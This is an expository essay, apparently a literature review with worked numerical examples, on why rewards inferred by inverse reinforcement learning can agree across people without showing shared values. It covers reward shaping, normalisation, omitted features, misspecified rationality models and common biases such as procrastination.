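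Two rewards that fit the same behaviour therefore differ by ν(s) − γE[ν(s')] for some function ν. Adding such a term is called potential shaping. The amount subtracted for the next state at each step is cancelled, on average, by the discounted ν added when the demonstrator reaches that state. Over the whole future, only ν of the starting state remains, which no action can change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and notes that the reward can also take any value in situations the demonstrator has no chance of meeting.

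The following example shows how this affects agreement. Ann and Ben can each take a one-evening first-aid course. Every evening until they have the certificate, each takes the course with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays at home. Once they have it, both spend half their evenings at home and half at the cinema. The discount rate is 0.9. Ann enjoys the course and gets nothing from the certificate. Ben finds the course much worse than an evening at home but wants the certificate. The first two columns below give their true rewards, with ν equal to zero everywhere for Ann and 5 for Ben once he has the certificate. The third gives the rewards an analyst would infer for both of them after fixing the reward for staying at home at zero.

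| | Ann | Ben | Inferred, home fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the course | −0.22 | −4.72 | 9.63 |
| Home, without the certificate | −1.61 | −1.61 | 0 |
| Any evening with the certificate | −0.69 | −0.19 | 0 |
| Chance of taking the course if it no longer led to a certificate | 80% | 4% | nearly 100% |

All three columns predict the recorded behaviour perfectly. The absurd-looking 9.63 follows from the convention that evenings at home are equally good with and without the certificate. Under that convention, taking the course mostly uses up the chance to take it later, so only a huge reward could explain why people take it so soon.

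The analyst would report perfect agreement between Ann and Ben. Another normalisation would change the inferred rewards but not the agreement, because the rewards depend only on the behaviour, the dynamics, the discount rate and the normalisation, which are the same for both. An analyst who finds that they still agree under several normalisations has therefore not tested whether they share values.

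### What a normalisation costs

Rawat and Rust describe two assumptions that economists usually use to settle ν. The first is that the reward has a known mathematical form with fewer unknowns than the behaviour can determine. The second is that every state has an anchor action whose reward is already known, often zero. In a study they review of people reading fiction in instalments, the anchor is to stop reading, which earns nothing from then on. They call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" because, if it is wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while its rewards and its predictions for new conditions are wrong.

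Machine learning researchers often make the choice without stating it. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods implicitly treat the value function as constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator is myopic. Applying this assumption to Ben would produce Ann's reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) expresses the common conventions as one formula, in which some weighted average of the rewards in each state must equal a number g(s) that the analyst specifies. Using an anchor action means putting all the weight on that action. In medicine, g could come from past patients' outcomes under standard care. Because g contributes the same numbers to everyone's inferred reward, it can add agreement as the estimator artefact does in the five-part model.

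The same paper also proves that if the dynamics and discount rate stay fixed, the difference in value between any two policies is the same whichever fitting reward the analyst uses. The normalisation therefore does no harm if the analyst only wants to know which of two evening routines would be better for Ben. Exact recovery matters when the analyst wants to predict behaviour in a changed environment or to interpret the reward itself, which includes comparing two people's rewards to learn whether they share values.

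The last row of the table shows what can go wrong when the environment changes. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose reward is inferred from city traffic. If the estimator confused what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car could drive well in the city and badly in the countryside. They also report an experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) in which a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of two legs. The robot could not move properly with a reward that had absorbed the original dynamics, but it learned to crawl with one from a method that learned the shaping term separately.

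Such failures do not always occur. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), whose model used control-group data from a field experiment to predict accurately how the treated group would change its behaviour. They also cite proofs that some predictions are the same under every normalisation. Observing the same people under sufficiently different dynamics can also identify ν up to a constant. But when the only evidence is agreement in one environment, the analyst has learned that people behave alike there, and needs the anchor assumption to infer what they value.

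### Features left out

Most applied estimators avoid this problem by restricting the reward to a weighted sum of a few features. These weights are much easier to determine than a separate number for every state and action, but the restriction is another reason the rewards inferred for different people may agree.

Suppose a driver's reward for an option is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the gap to the car in front and x₂ is the smoothness of the ride. The analyst records only the gap. On the roads in question the two features go together, so that

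x₂ = δx₁ + u

The slope δ is how much smoother the ride gets for each extra unit of gap, and u is the part of smoothness that has nothing to do with the gap. Substituting this into the reward gives

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + δw₂)x₁ + w₂u

The estimator sees choices that depend on the gap with a strength of w₁ + δw₂, and it treats the remaining term as noise. So

inferred weight on the gap ≈ w₁ + δw₂

Suppose driver A cares only about the gap, with weights of 1 and 0, and driver B cares only about smoothness, with weights of 0 and 1.25. On a motorway, a longer gap means less braking, so δ might be 0.8. A's inferred weight is then 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, and B's is 0 + 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. The two drivers have no values in common but get the same inferred reward. In town, other drivers may cut into a long gap and make the ride jerkier, so suppose δ is −0.4. A's inferred weight is still 1, but B's is now −0.5,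 and B appears to prefer driving close to the car in front.

The formula is exact for ordinary linear regression but only approximate for choice models. In a choice model, the leftover term makes B's choices less consistent, and because the estimator fixes the noise level in advance, this inconsistency shrinks the estimated weight. If both features differ between options by about one unit, B's motorway weight would be closer to 0.9 than to 1. In a sequential problem, the relevant features are discounted totals over the whole drive, and δ links those totals.

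The agreement would hold between sessions and with other drivers like B, for as long as the roads keep the same δ.

### Options that the demonstrator never considered

An estimator also needs a list of what the demonstrator could have done, because the probability of a choice depends on the alternatives. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate this with a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

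Repeated purchases make the mistake worse. Suppose the robot is considering two hypotheses, that the flashy packet is worth one unit more to the shopper or that the cheap one is. With β = 1, it gives a flashy purchase a probability of 73% under the first and 27% under the second. Each purchase multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so after ten purchases even odds become about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the first. The correct odds are still even, because a shopper who saw only one packet didn't choose between two. The robot would infer the same reward, with the same near certainty, for a bargain hunter and a lover of shiny wrapping who both overlook the cheap packet.

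Freedman and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. Some squares held lava, one corner was the goal, and the true reward was a weighted sum of lava, goal and a penalty for each step. The simulated human picked the best path from one set, while the robot assumed the human was choosing from another. In 24 random cases for each type of mistake, the researchers measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than one that knew the right set.

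The median regret was zero for every type, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did, but the averages differed. When the best path was open to the human and the robot knew it, average regret was close to zero (0.04 if the robot's set was too small, −0.04 if it was too large, and −0.001 if the two sets only partly overlapped). When the robot wrongly believed that the human could have taken the best path, average regret was 0.23 if its set included all the human's options. If its set included only some of them, average regret was 2.06 and reached 24.7 in one case.

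The worst results came when the human's path was the worst one in the robot's set. In one example, the human had two bad paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained shorter paths with less lava, so it inferred that the human liked long paths and lava. In another test, the simulated human considered only paths that ended at the goal, as a person might on hearing the word "goal", and this alone led to a regret of 0.67.

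The researchers simulated one human at a time in toy worlds and did not measure agreement, but their setup applies directly to it. If two people have the same blind spot and the robot assumes the same wrong list of options for both, the rewards it infers for them will share an error. Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, since the harmful cases mostly came from leaving out options that the human really had. This is not a complete solution, because in the peanut example the robot's list was already too long.

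### Information missing from the record

Sometimes the demonstrator knew something the dataset omits. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) describe doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the dataset lacks blood pressure, standard IRL will infer that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

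Suppose two hospitals both work this way. If each decision stands alone, the inferred advantage of B is log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10 at both, and the analyst would report that their doctors share a preference for B. The doctors actually share a rule for choosing between A and B, which the analyst has missed. At a third hospital with the same rule, where 60% of patients have low blood pressure, the inferred advantage is −0.41, so its doctors would seem to disagree with the others even though only the patients differ.

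Benac and colleagues try to measure how much information is missing from the recorded data. They first fit an ordinary reward to the data, then freeze it and let each patient's or traveller's reward deviate from it, with a penalty on the size of the deviations. Their estimate of the missing information is the smallest total deviation that makes the actions look close to optimal.

They checked this on simulated navigation tasks in which the traveller turned left or right depending on a hidden variable. Standard IRL predicted 68% of the actions correctly at the turning point, and the new method predicted 99.6%. The average deviation was 1.2 with one hidden variable and 2.7 with two independent ones. On real intensive care records, the deviation was 13.7 when the estimator used only the time, 13.6 when it also used some features that predict treatment poorly, and 5.6 when it used the full record.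 So leaving out features that hardly affect decisions barely changed the deviation, as the omitted-feature formula would suggest for a feature with a weight near zero.

The method relies on trusting the doctors, so if some of their inconsistency is real error, the deviation will overstate what is missing. It can also understate what is missing, because the method detects only behaviour that the recorded features cannot explain. In the motorway example there may be hardly any such behaviour. If smoothness depended on the gap alone, driver B's choices would look like those of someone who cares about the gap, and the deviation would be close to zero. A large deviation is therefore a good reason to distrust agreement between two datasets, but a small one is only mildly reassuring.

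### When the features are complete

Omitting a feature does no lasting harm if nobody cares about it. It does little harm if the feature is unrelated to the recorded ones, because δ is then zero and the weights only shrink. The most reliable protection is to record every feature that people are likely to care about, but this works only if the behaviour contains information about each feature separately.

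*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that standard IRL assumes the same pattern of attention in every demonstration, although people who get no guidance may neglect some features. Its method collects extra demonstrations after directing the person's attention to the neglected features, then fits one reward to both batches while letting the reliability of the choices differ between them. Without such a step, two people who both overlooked a feature could appear to agree that it doesn't matter.

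The other obstacle is that features often move together, and then the prior matters again. Suppose the motorway analyst records both gap and smoothness, which still correlate at 0.8, and gives each weight a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If there is only enough driving to estimate either weight on its own with a standard error of 1, the estimates for gap and smoothness will average 0.40 and 0.24 for driver A, and 0.30 and 0.51 for driver B. Each driver seems to want some of both, because the recordings contain few moments when one feature changed without the other, so the prior strongly influences how the weight is divided between them. With a hundred times as much driving, the estimates become 0.97 and 0.02 for A, and 0.03 and 1.22 for B, and the apparent agreement disappears.

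## Shared models of rationality

An analyst can record every relevant feature, choose a sensible prior and still infer the wrong reward. Behaviour depends on what the demonstrator values and on how the demonstrator turns those values into actions, and the recordings show only the combined result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the analyst tries to infer both at once. They call the rule that turns a reward function into a policy a planner, p, and it contains all the demonstrator's skill, foresight and bias. A planner and a reward function R together explain a policy π if

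p(R) = π

The first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, since the planner can ignore the reward and return π. So a complete record of what a driver would do in every situation would not rule out any reward function. Potential shaping is a milder problem, because observing the same person under different dynamics can narrow down the reward function. When the planner is unknown, more environments need not help, since the planner can be arbitrary in those too.

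### Why simpler explanations are no better

Most of these planners are absurd, and preferring simple explanations does not rule them all out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and found that three absurd explanations, which fit any policy, are among the simplest. The table applies them to a driver who stops at red lights.

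| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns the driver's policy whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing, and stops anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Wants each action for its own sake, and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the driver does, 0 for anything else | Wants to run the light, and always does the opposite of what it wants |

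Any pair that explains the policy can also generate it, by running p on R, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. Each pair in the table is that program plus a line or two, so all three are close to the minimum length.

A sensible explanation probably needs more code, because it has to separate what the driver wants from the driver's mistakes in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what they will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible planner would have to include the size of each effect. This part of the argument is qualitative, and Armstrong and Mindermann state its conclusion as a conjecture. The result also depends on the programming language, since a contrived language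 could represent the sensible explanation with a single character.

The problem of reversed rewards is harder to avoid. If we multiply the reward in the sensible explanation by −1 and have the planner reverse the sign again before planning, the policy stays the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to determine whether a person wants something or its opposite.

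Such reversals can be quite plausible. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which are good. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that he has those cards. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other in this situation. Looking at how Alice reached her decision could show which one she has, provided the analyst can tell which parts of her thinking represent the cards and which represent Bob.

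Agreement would not reveal that the inferred rewards had the wrong sign either. Suppose an estimator assumed that people always do the opposite of what they want. For each of two careful drivers, it would return the usual inferred reward with every sign reversed. The correlation between the two drivers' rewards would be the same as before, and so would the stability across sessions and datasets. Researchers would avoid building such an estimator because of a belief about people that did not come from the recordings.

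### People who agree about one another

People constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgements often match. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human judges too, so judges who agree must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose finding a small set of them to build into estimators.

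The shared assumptions may well be right, since people resemble one another and a judge who imagines being in someone else's place is using roughly the right kind of planner. But agreement between judges does not make the assumptions right, and there is some evidence that the assumptions vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Miller (1984), who found that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite Slovic and Tversky (1974), who found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

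### How small an error is enough

In practice, analysts assume a particular planner, such as Boltzmann rationality, and hope that it is close enough to the true one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, defined what counts as close enough. They use a distance d between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost any two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

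A wrong β is harmless. If the demonstrator's β is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, then with unlimited data the inferred reward is twice the true reward, which changes no preference. In their longer paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model can be wrong only in β if the inferred reward has to rank every policy correctly.

The standard is much easier to meet if the inferred reward only has to pick out the best policy. Any demonstrator who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often then meets it. This condition allows for a lot of ordinary sloppiness, but not for a procrastinator who puts things off more often than not. Models that assume perfectly optimal behaviour tolerate no misspecification, even by this easier standard.

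The other results are less comforting. The first concerns small changes in behaviour. A rationality model is continuous if a slight change in the reward changes behaviour only slightly, as with Boltzmann rationality. For any continuous model, and for any ε < 1 and δ > 0, there are rewards R₁ and R₂ such that

d(R₁, R₂) > ε although ‖π₁ − π₂‖ ≤ δ

Nearly opposite rewards can lead to nearly identical policies. Suppose that overtaking is worth 0.04 more than staying behind to one driver and 0.04 less to another. With β = 1, the first overtakes 51% of the time and the second 49%. An analyst would need about 2,400 recorded choices to distinguish 51% from 49% at the 5% significance level. Requiring all rewards to have a minimum size does not prevent this, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of a shaping term that affects no choice.

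### Discount rates and dynamics

The remaining results concern the discount rate and the dynamics. Suppose a person choosing between a reward of 1 now and a larger reward ten steps later picks each half the time. Under Boltzmann rationality, the two options must then be worth the same, so the later reward is 1/γ^10, where γ is the discount rate. If the person's discount rate is 0.9, the later reward is 2.87, but an analyst who assumes 0.95 will infer 1.67.

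A second person discounts at 0.95, values the later reward at 1.67, and also chooses each option half the time. The estimator returns 1.67 for both people, which is correct only for the second. If the delay fell to five steps and β were 3, the first person would wait 89% of the time and the second 71%.

In this example a smaller error in the discount rate would do less damage. But Skalse and Abate show that, in general, the distance between the inferred and the true reward can be 0.5 or more for any two different discount rates, however close. Potential shaping makes this possible. Suppose a traveller who discounts at 0.949 can go straight to a destination or by way of a village. Adding 4,745 to the reward for entering the village and subtracting 5,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later does not change the traveller's behaviour, since 0.949 × 5,000 = 4,745. But for an analyst who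 assumes 0.95, the same changes lower the detour's value by 5 units.

The proof uses pairs of travellers, one with the original reward and one with the altered reward. As with Ann and Ben, the estimator must return the same reward for both. When the two true rewards are far apart, that inferred reward cannot be close to both.

The same holds for the dynamics. Skalse and Abate use a grid on which the ground is either firm or slippery, and the following numbers fit their example. Two people believe the ground is slippery, so a step east will take them due east, north-east or south-east with equal probability. The first gains 1 from any eastward movement and loses 1 from any westward one. The second loses 1 from moving due east and gains 2 from moving north-east or south-east, and the signs are reversed for westward moves. A step east is worth (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 to the first and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3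 = 1 to the second, so they act alike. An analyst who knows the ground is firm, and assumes both people know it too, will infer that both like going due east, although the second would rather go west on firm ground.

These results are all worst cases. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, so a single contrived pair is enough to break it, even if few people would value stopping in a village at 4,745 and leaving it at −5,000. They suggest that restricting the candidate rewards, for instance to simple ones, might rescue some guarantees, but only if the true reward is among those that remain. The protection therefore depends on whether the feature set can express the true reward. The theorems show that a nearly correct rationality model does not by itself ensure accurate inference, and that two people's inferred rewards can agree perfectly while their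 true rewards differ in almost any way. They do not show how often estimators go wrong in practice.

### When a wrong β does matter

The result that a wrong β only rescales the reward assumes unlimited data. With limited data, β also determines how much weight the demonstrations get relative to the prior. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) makes this trade-off explicit with a Bayesian method that minimises the sum of two terms. The first term, the only one containing β, measures how badly the inferred values predict the demonstrator's actions, and the second measures how far the inferred reward strays from the prior.

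Suppose the prior for the weight on speed again has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. With the correct β of 1, the recordings alone give estimates of +3 for one driver and −3 for another, each with a standard error of 1. Combining these estimates with the prior gives 2.5 and −0.5, so the drivers disagree about speed.

If the analyst assumes β = 0.25 instead, the same choices imply weights four times as large, +12 and −12, with a standard error of 4. The prior now dominates, and the inferred weights are 2.59 and 1.18, so both drivers seem to like speed. With a hundred times as much data and the same estimates, the inferred weights would be 10.6 and −10.1 under the wrong β and 2.99 and −2.95 under the right one. The error is then close to a pure rescaling, as the theorem predicts.

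Overestimating β causes a different problem, because the estimator treats slips as deliberate and becomes confident in a reward that explains them. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, prove that the probability of a suboptimal choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For a choice one unit worse than the best available, it is at most 37% with β = 1 and less than 1% with β = 5. If the person never slips, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the analyst assumes.

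Ghosal and colleagues tested these effects on simulated people in small grid worlds. They gave the simulated person four known rewards to pursue and estimated β from five pieces of feedback on each. They then inferred an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the feedback was very noisy, the fitted β worked much better than the common default of 1 and about as well as the true β. Fitting β also helped when people had systematic biases, and in a study with real participants.

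They advise analysts who cannot estimate β accurately to err on the low side. This is good advice for a robot, which should hedge when it is unsure, but poor advice for someone who wants to know whether two people share values, because a low β leaves both inferred rewards close to the shared prior. Their calibration method is the better option, although it assumes that people pursue an assigned reward the same way they pursue their own.

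### The case for optimism

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though their first result is negative. They measure the error in a rationality model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the probabilities move apart. For any problem with continuous actions and any dataset, there is a possible demonstrator whose divergence from the assumed model is arbitrarily small, yet whose inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

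Such a demonstrator has to be very peculiar. In Hong and colleagues' example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter θ sets whether the person likes low or high numbers. The person behaves as the model expects unless θ is below 0.001, in which case numbers in a tiny window around the one in the dataset become a billion times more likely. If the window is a trillionth wide, the divergence is only about 0.02. Yet if the recorded number is close to 1, the estimator will infer that someone who strongly prefers low numbers likes high ones. The bias has to fall exactly around the recorded number, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

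Their main result rules such cases out with an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for something has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make that action more likely again. They then prove that

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) × E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ̃ and θ* are the parameters of the inferred and true rewards, π̃ and π* are the assumed and true policies, and c measures how strongly the assumption holds. The left side averages over datasets, and the right side averages over the situations the demonstrator visits. Halving the error in the rationality model halves the bound on the squared error in the reward.

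Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when the only mistake is in the discount rate or the dynamics. These bounds are linear too, but they can be very loose. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount rates of 0.95 and 0.949, their formula allows a divergence of up to 3.1. A model within that bound could give a 4% chance to something the person always does. With rates of 0.95 and 0.90, the formula gives 80, which exceeds the largest divergence possible in such a problem. The bounds therefore guarantee little at the discount rates analysts commonly use, and the experiments matter more.

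In the first experiments, a simulated person moved around a grid with lava to avoid, a nearby waypoint worth 1 and a more distant goal whose value the estimator had to infer. Each move had a 30% chance of going in an unintended direction. The person either underestimated this chance or discounted the future too heavily, while the estimator assumed neither. As the bias grew stronger, the error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad. There the estimator had to infer the pad's location, and the simulated players misjudged the power of their engines or had not finished learning the game.

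The last experiment used recordings of ten real people, all colleagues of the researchers. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the ten together, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position of the pad fell as the model got closer to the imitation.

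This is evidence that better rationality models lead to better rewards. It does not show how to find a better model when the reward is unknown, because the researchers knew where the pad was when they built the imitation. The pooled data also cannot show whether ten separate estimates would have agreed. They might well have, since people who all crash too early would all seem to be aiming for a pad closer to the start.

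Skalse and Abate object that two rewards can have similar parameters but rank policies in opposite orders. They add that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, which is usually false, and do not establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues concede much of this and describe a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. In each experiment, the estimator inferred only one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad, which leaves little room for the shaping terms that the pessimistic theorems rely on. An analyst who already knows the form of the reward can therefore expect small modelling errors to do limited damage, but one who infers a separate reward for every situation cannot.

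### Learning the planner from data

If the standard rationality models are wrong, the analyst could try to learn a better one. Hong and colleagues report an encouraging finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who showed that when the analyst knows a person's bias, the person's behaviour can reveal more about the reward than optimal behaviour would. A biased person may react to differences that a perfect planner would ignore.

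Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tried to learn the planner from demonstrations on a set of similar tasks. They learned the planner and the reward in separate steps, and concluded that learning the planner is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. This is unsurprising given the no-free-lunch theorem, since some assumption has to separate the planner from the reward. That assumption can be that the analyst knows the reward on some of the tasks, or that people are close to noisily rational. One attempt of the second kind starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a promising first try.

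The choice of assumption affects what agreement can show. Suppose an analyst pools data from ten people and assumes that they all plan alike. Any difference in how far ahead they look will appear as a difference in their values. If the analyst instead assumes that the ten share a reward and differ only in their planning, their inferred rewards will agree perfectly because the analyst assumed they would. A learned planner that starts from noisy rationality falls in between, and where the data are thin, it will stay near that starting point for everyone.

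### Different feedback, same model

An analyst might hope to avoid all this by using another kind of evidence, such as asking people which of two recorded drives they prefer. But the usual formula for such comparisons is Boltzmann rationality again:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

where r(A) is the total reward in drive A. Ghosal and colleagues note that several research groups with different motivations arrived at the Boltzmann model for demonstrations at around the same time. They also cite work by Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), who showed how to interpret comparisons, corrections, emergency stops and several other kinds of feedback as Boltzmann choices. This makes it convenient to combine them, but it also means that an analyst can change the type of data completely without changing the rationality model.

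The comparison formula also assumes that people judge the outcome of a drive rather than how well the driver did. Suppose drive A takes place in heavy traffic and earns a total reward of 2 out of a possible 3, while drive B takes place on an empty road and earns 5 out of a possible 9. A person judging the outcome should prefer B, but a person judging the driving may prefer A, which fell short of the best possible reward by 1 instead of 4. With β = 1, the formula gives A only a 5% chance of being chosen. If people choose A regularly, the estimator has to assign heavy traffic a higher reward to explain their choices, and it will do the same for everyone who judges the driving.

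Comparisons do avoid one source of error, because the person does not have to plan or steer. Wrong assumptions about driving skill will distort rewards inferred from demonstrations more than rewards inferred from comparisons, so the two will disagree. Errors that affect both kinds of data stay hidden. If someone discounts the future at 0.9 both when driving and when watching recordings, but both estimators assume 0.95, then in the earlier example each will value the later reward at 1.67, while the person's true value is 2.87. A third estimator that used a neural network in place of weighted features but kept the same discount rate would also return 1.67.

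## Biases common to all demonstrators

People often depart from an assumed rationality model in the same way. They put off tedious work, overlook the same hazards and make the same arithmetic mistakes. An estimator that ignores such a tendency will err in the same direction for everyone who has it. If people departed from the model in many different ways, the errors in their inferred rewards would scatter and the analyst would see disagreement.

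### Putting off a task

In a 2017 example by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which carries a penalty of 1, or relax, which carries none. Doing the work earns her a later reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay, but she can't earn it after the ninth day. Alice relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth. The analyst knows the penalty for working and has to infer R.

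One of the two estimators that Steinhardt and Evans compared assumed that Alice plans optimally, apart from an unknown amount of random noise. After Alice had relaxed for six days, it gave a very high probability that R was below 1, meaning that the paper was not worth the work to her. This inference is sound if the assumption holds, because an optimal planner who is ever going to do the task does it on the first day. When Alice finally worked, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started. An optimal planner without noise would never wait until the last day and then work, so the estimator attributed all nine days to noise, and very noisy choices reveal little about R.

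The other estimator also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward's weight falls steeply over the first days of delay and more slowly after that. With a weight of 1/(1 + t), for example, a reward counts for half as much if it comes tomorrow as it would today, a third as much the day after tomorrow and a tenth as much in nine days. This estimator inferred the reward, the noise and the strength of discounting together, and it never became confident that Alice did not care.

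Suppose the analyst watches three people with the same task and the same nine days. For simplicity, each gives full weight to today and half weight to everything later, and the penalty for delay is almost zero. Working today is then worth −1 + R/2, and planning to work tomorrow is worth (−1 + R)/2.

| | Carla | Dan | Erin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for finishing, R | 3 | 30 | 0.5 |
| Value of working today | 0.5 | 14 | −0.75 |
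| Value of working tomorrow | 1 | 14.5 | −0.25 |
| Behaviour with nine days | Works on day 9 | Works on day 9 | Never works |
| R inferred after day 8, assuming optimal planning | Below 1 | Below 1 | Below 1 |
| Behaviour if the deadline is day 1 | Works | Works | Does not work |

Waiting halves the weight on the effort but does not change the weight on the reward, so putting the task off raises its value by 0.5, whatever R is. Carla and Dan therefore behave identically, although Dan cares ten times as much. Foreseeing their own delay would not change this, because on the first day they would still prefer working on the ninth day to working at once.

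The three records are identical for eight days, so the analyst can report perfect agreement that nobody cares about the task. This is right about Erin, but the estimate of how much Dan cares is too low by a factor of more than 30.

From what each person does on day 9, the last day, an estimator that knew about the halving could conclude that R is above 2 for Carla and Dan and below 2 for Erin, since the task is then worth doing only if R/2 exceeds 1. Moving the deadline to the first day would separate Erin from the others immediately, even for the estimator that assumes optimal planning, which would now infer that R is above 1 for Carla and Dan. To separate Carla from Dan, the analyst would also have to make the work harder. If it took 2 units of effort instead of 1, Carla would give up and Dan would not.

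Real records are often less complete than this. Steinhardt and Evans expect analysts to have many short snapshots of different people and few long records. If an analyst saw one random day from each of 900 people like Carla and Dan, about 800 would be relaxing. Checking the model's predictions would not reveal the mistake either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts correctly 99% of the time, and it would do equally well for everyone else with a similar goal.

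### Assuming the right kind of bias

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much error the standard assumption causes in reward inference. They simulated biased people by changing the Bellman equation, the recursive formula that defines optimal planning, one part at a time. Some were too optimistic about what would happen next, some overestimated their control over chance events, some weighed losses more heavily than gains, and some looked only a few steps ahead. Because the people were simulated, Chan and colleagues knew the true rewards.

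They then inferred rewards twice, once with the correct model of the bias and once assuming Boltzmann rationality. The Boltzmann assumption could give worse results than keeping the prior and ignoring the behaviour. In one of their grids, a large reward lies far away and a smaller one nearby. A person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the small one and walks to it. The Boltzmann estimator infers that the two rewards must be nearly equal, because a far-sighted person would otherwise have made the longer trip. It would infer the same about every short-sighted person on that grid, however much each would have enjoyed the large reward.

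A rough model of the bias is often enough. In many cases the estimator beat the Boltzmann one even when it assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount rate. A rough model also works for the three procrastinators. If the analyst assumes that people weight the future at 0.7 when the true figure is 0.5, the last day implies an R above 1.43 for Carla and Dan and below 1.43 for Erin. The threshold is wrong, but all three people are still on the correct side of it.

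In the same study, Chan and colleagues found that a known bias can make behaviour more informative. They simulated drivers merging on a motorway with four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the estimator assigned the true reward a probability of only about 25%, the same as guessing. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake, and the typical probability on the true reward rose to about 50%.

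Apart from the merging task, all of these results come from simulated people in small problems. Chan and colleagues also studied one person's reward at a time and had a list of candidate biases to choose from. An analyst of real behaviour has to decide which bias to assume before getting any of these gains.

### What people fail to notice

Some shared errors come from what people know or see. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An estimator that assumes people have full knowledge may infer that this person wanted a walk. If the café's website lists the wrong hours, the estimator may make the same mistake about everyone who relied on the site.

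Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, studied drivers with limited attention. Their model assumes that a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road, with only some of the objects on it. The driver chooses this picture at the start by trading off the quality of the resulting plan against the number of objects to keep in mind. A personal bias makes the driver more or less likely to include certain kinds of object.

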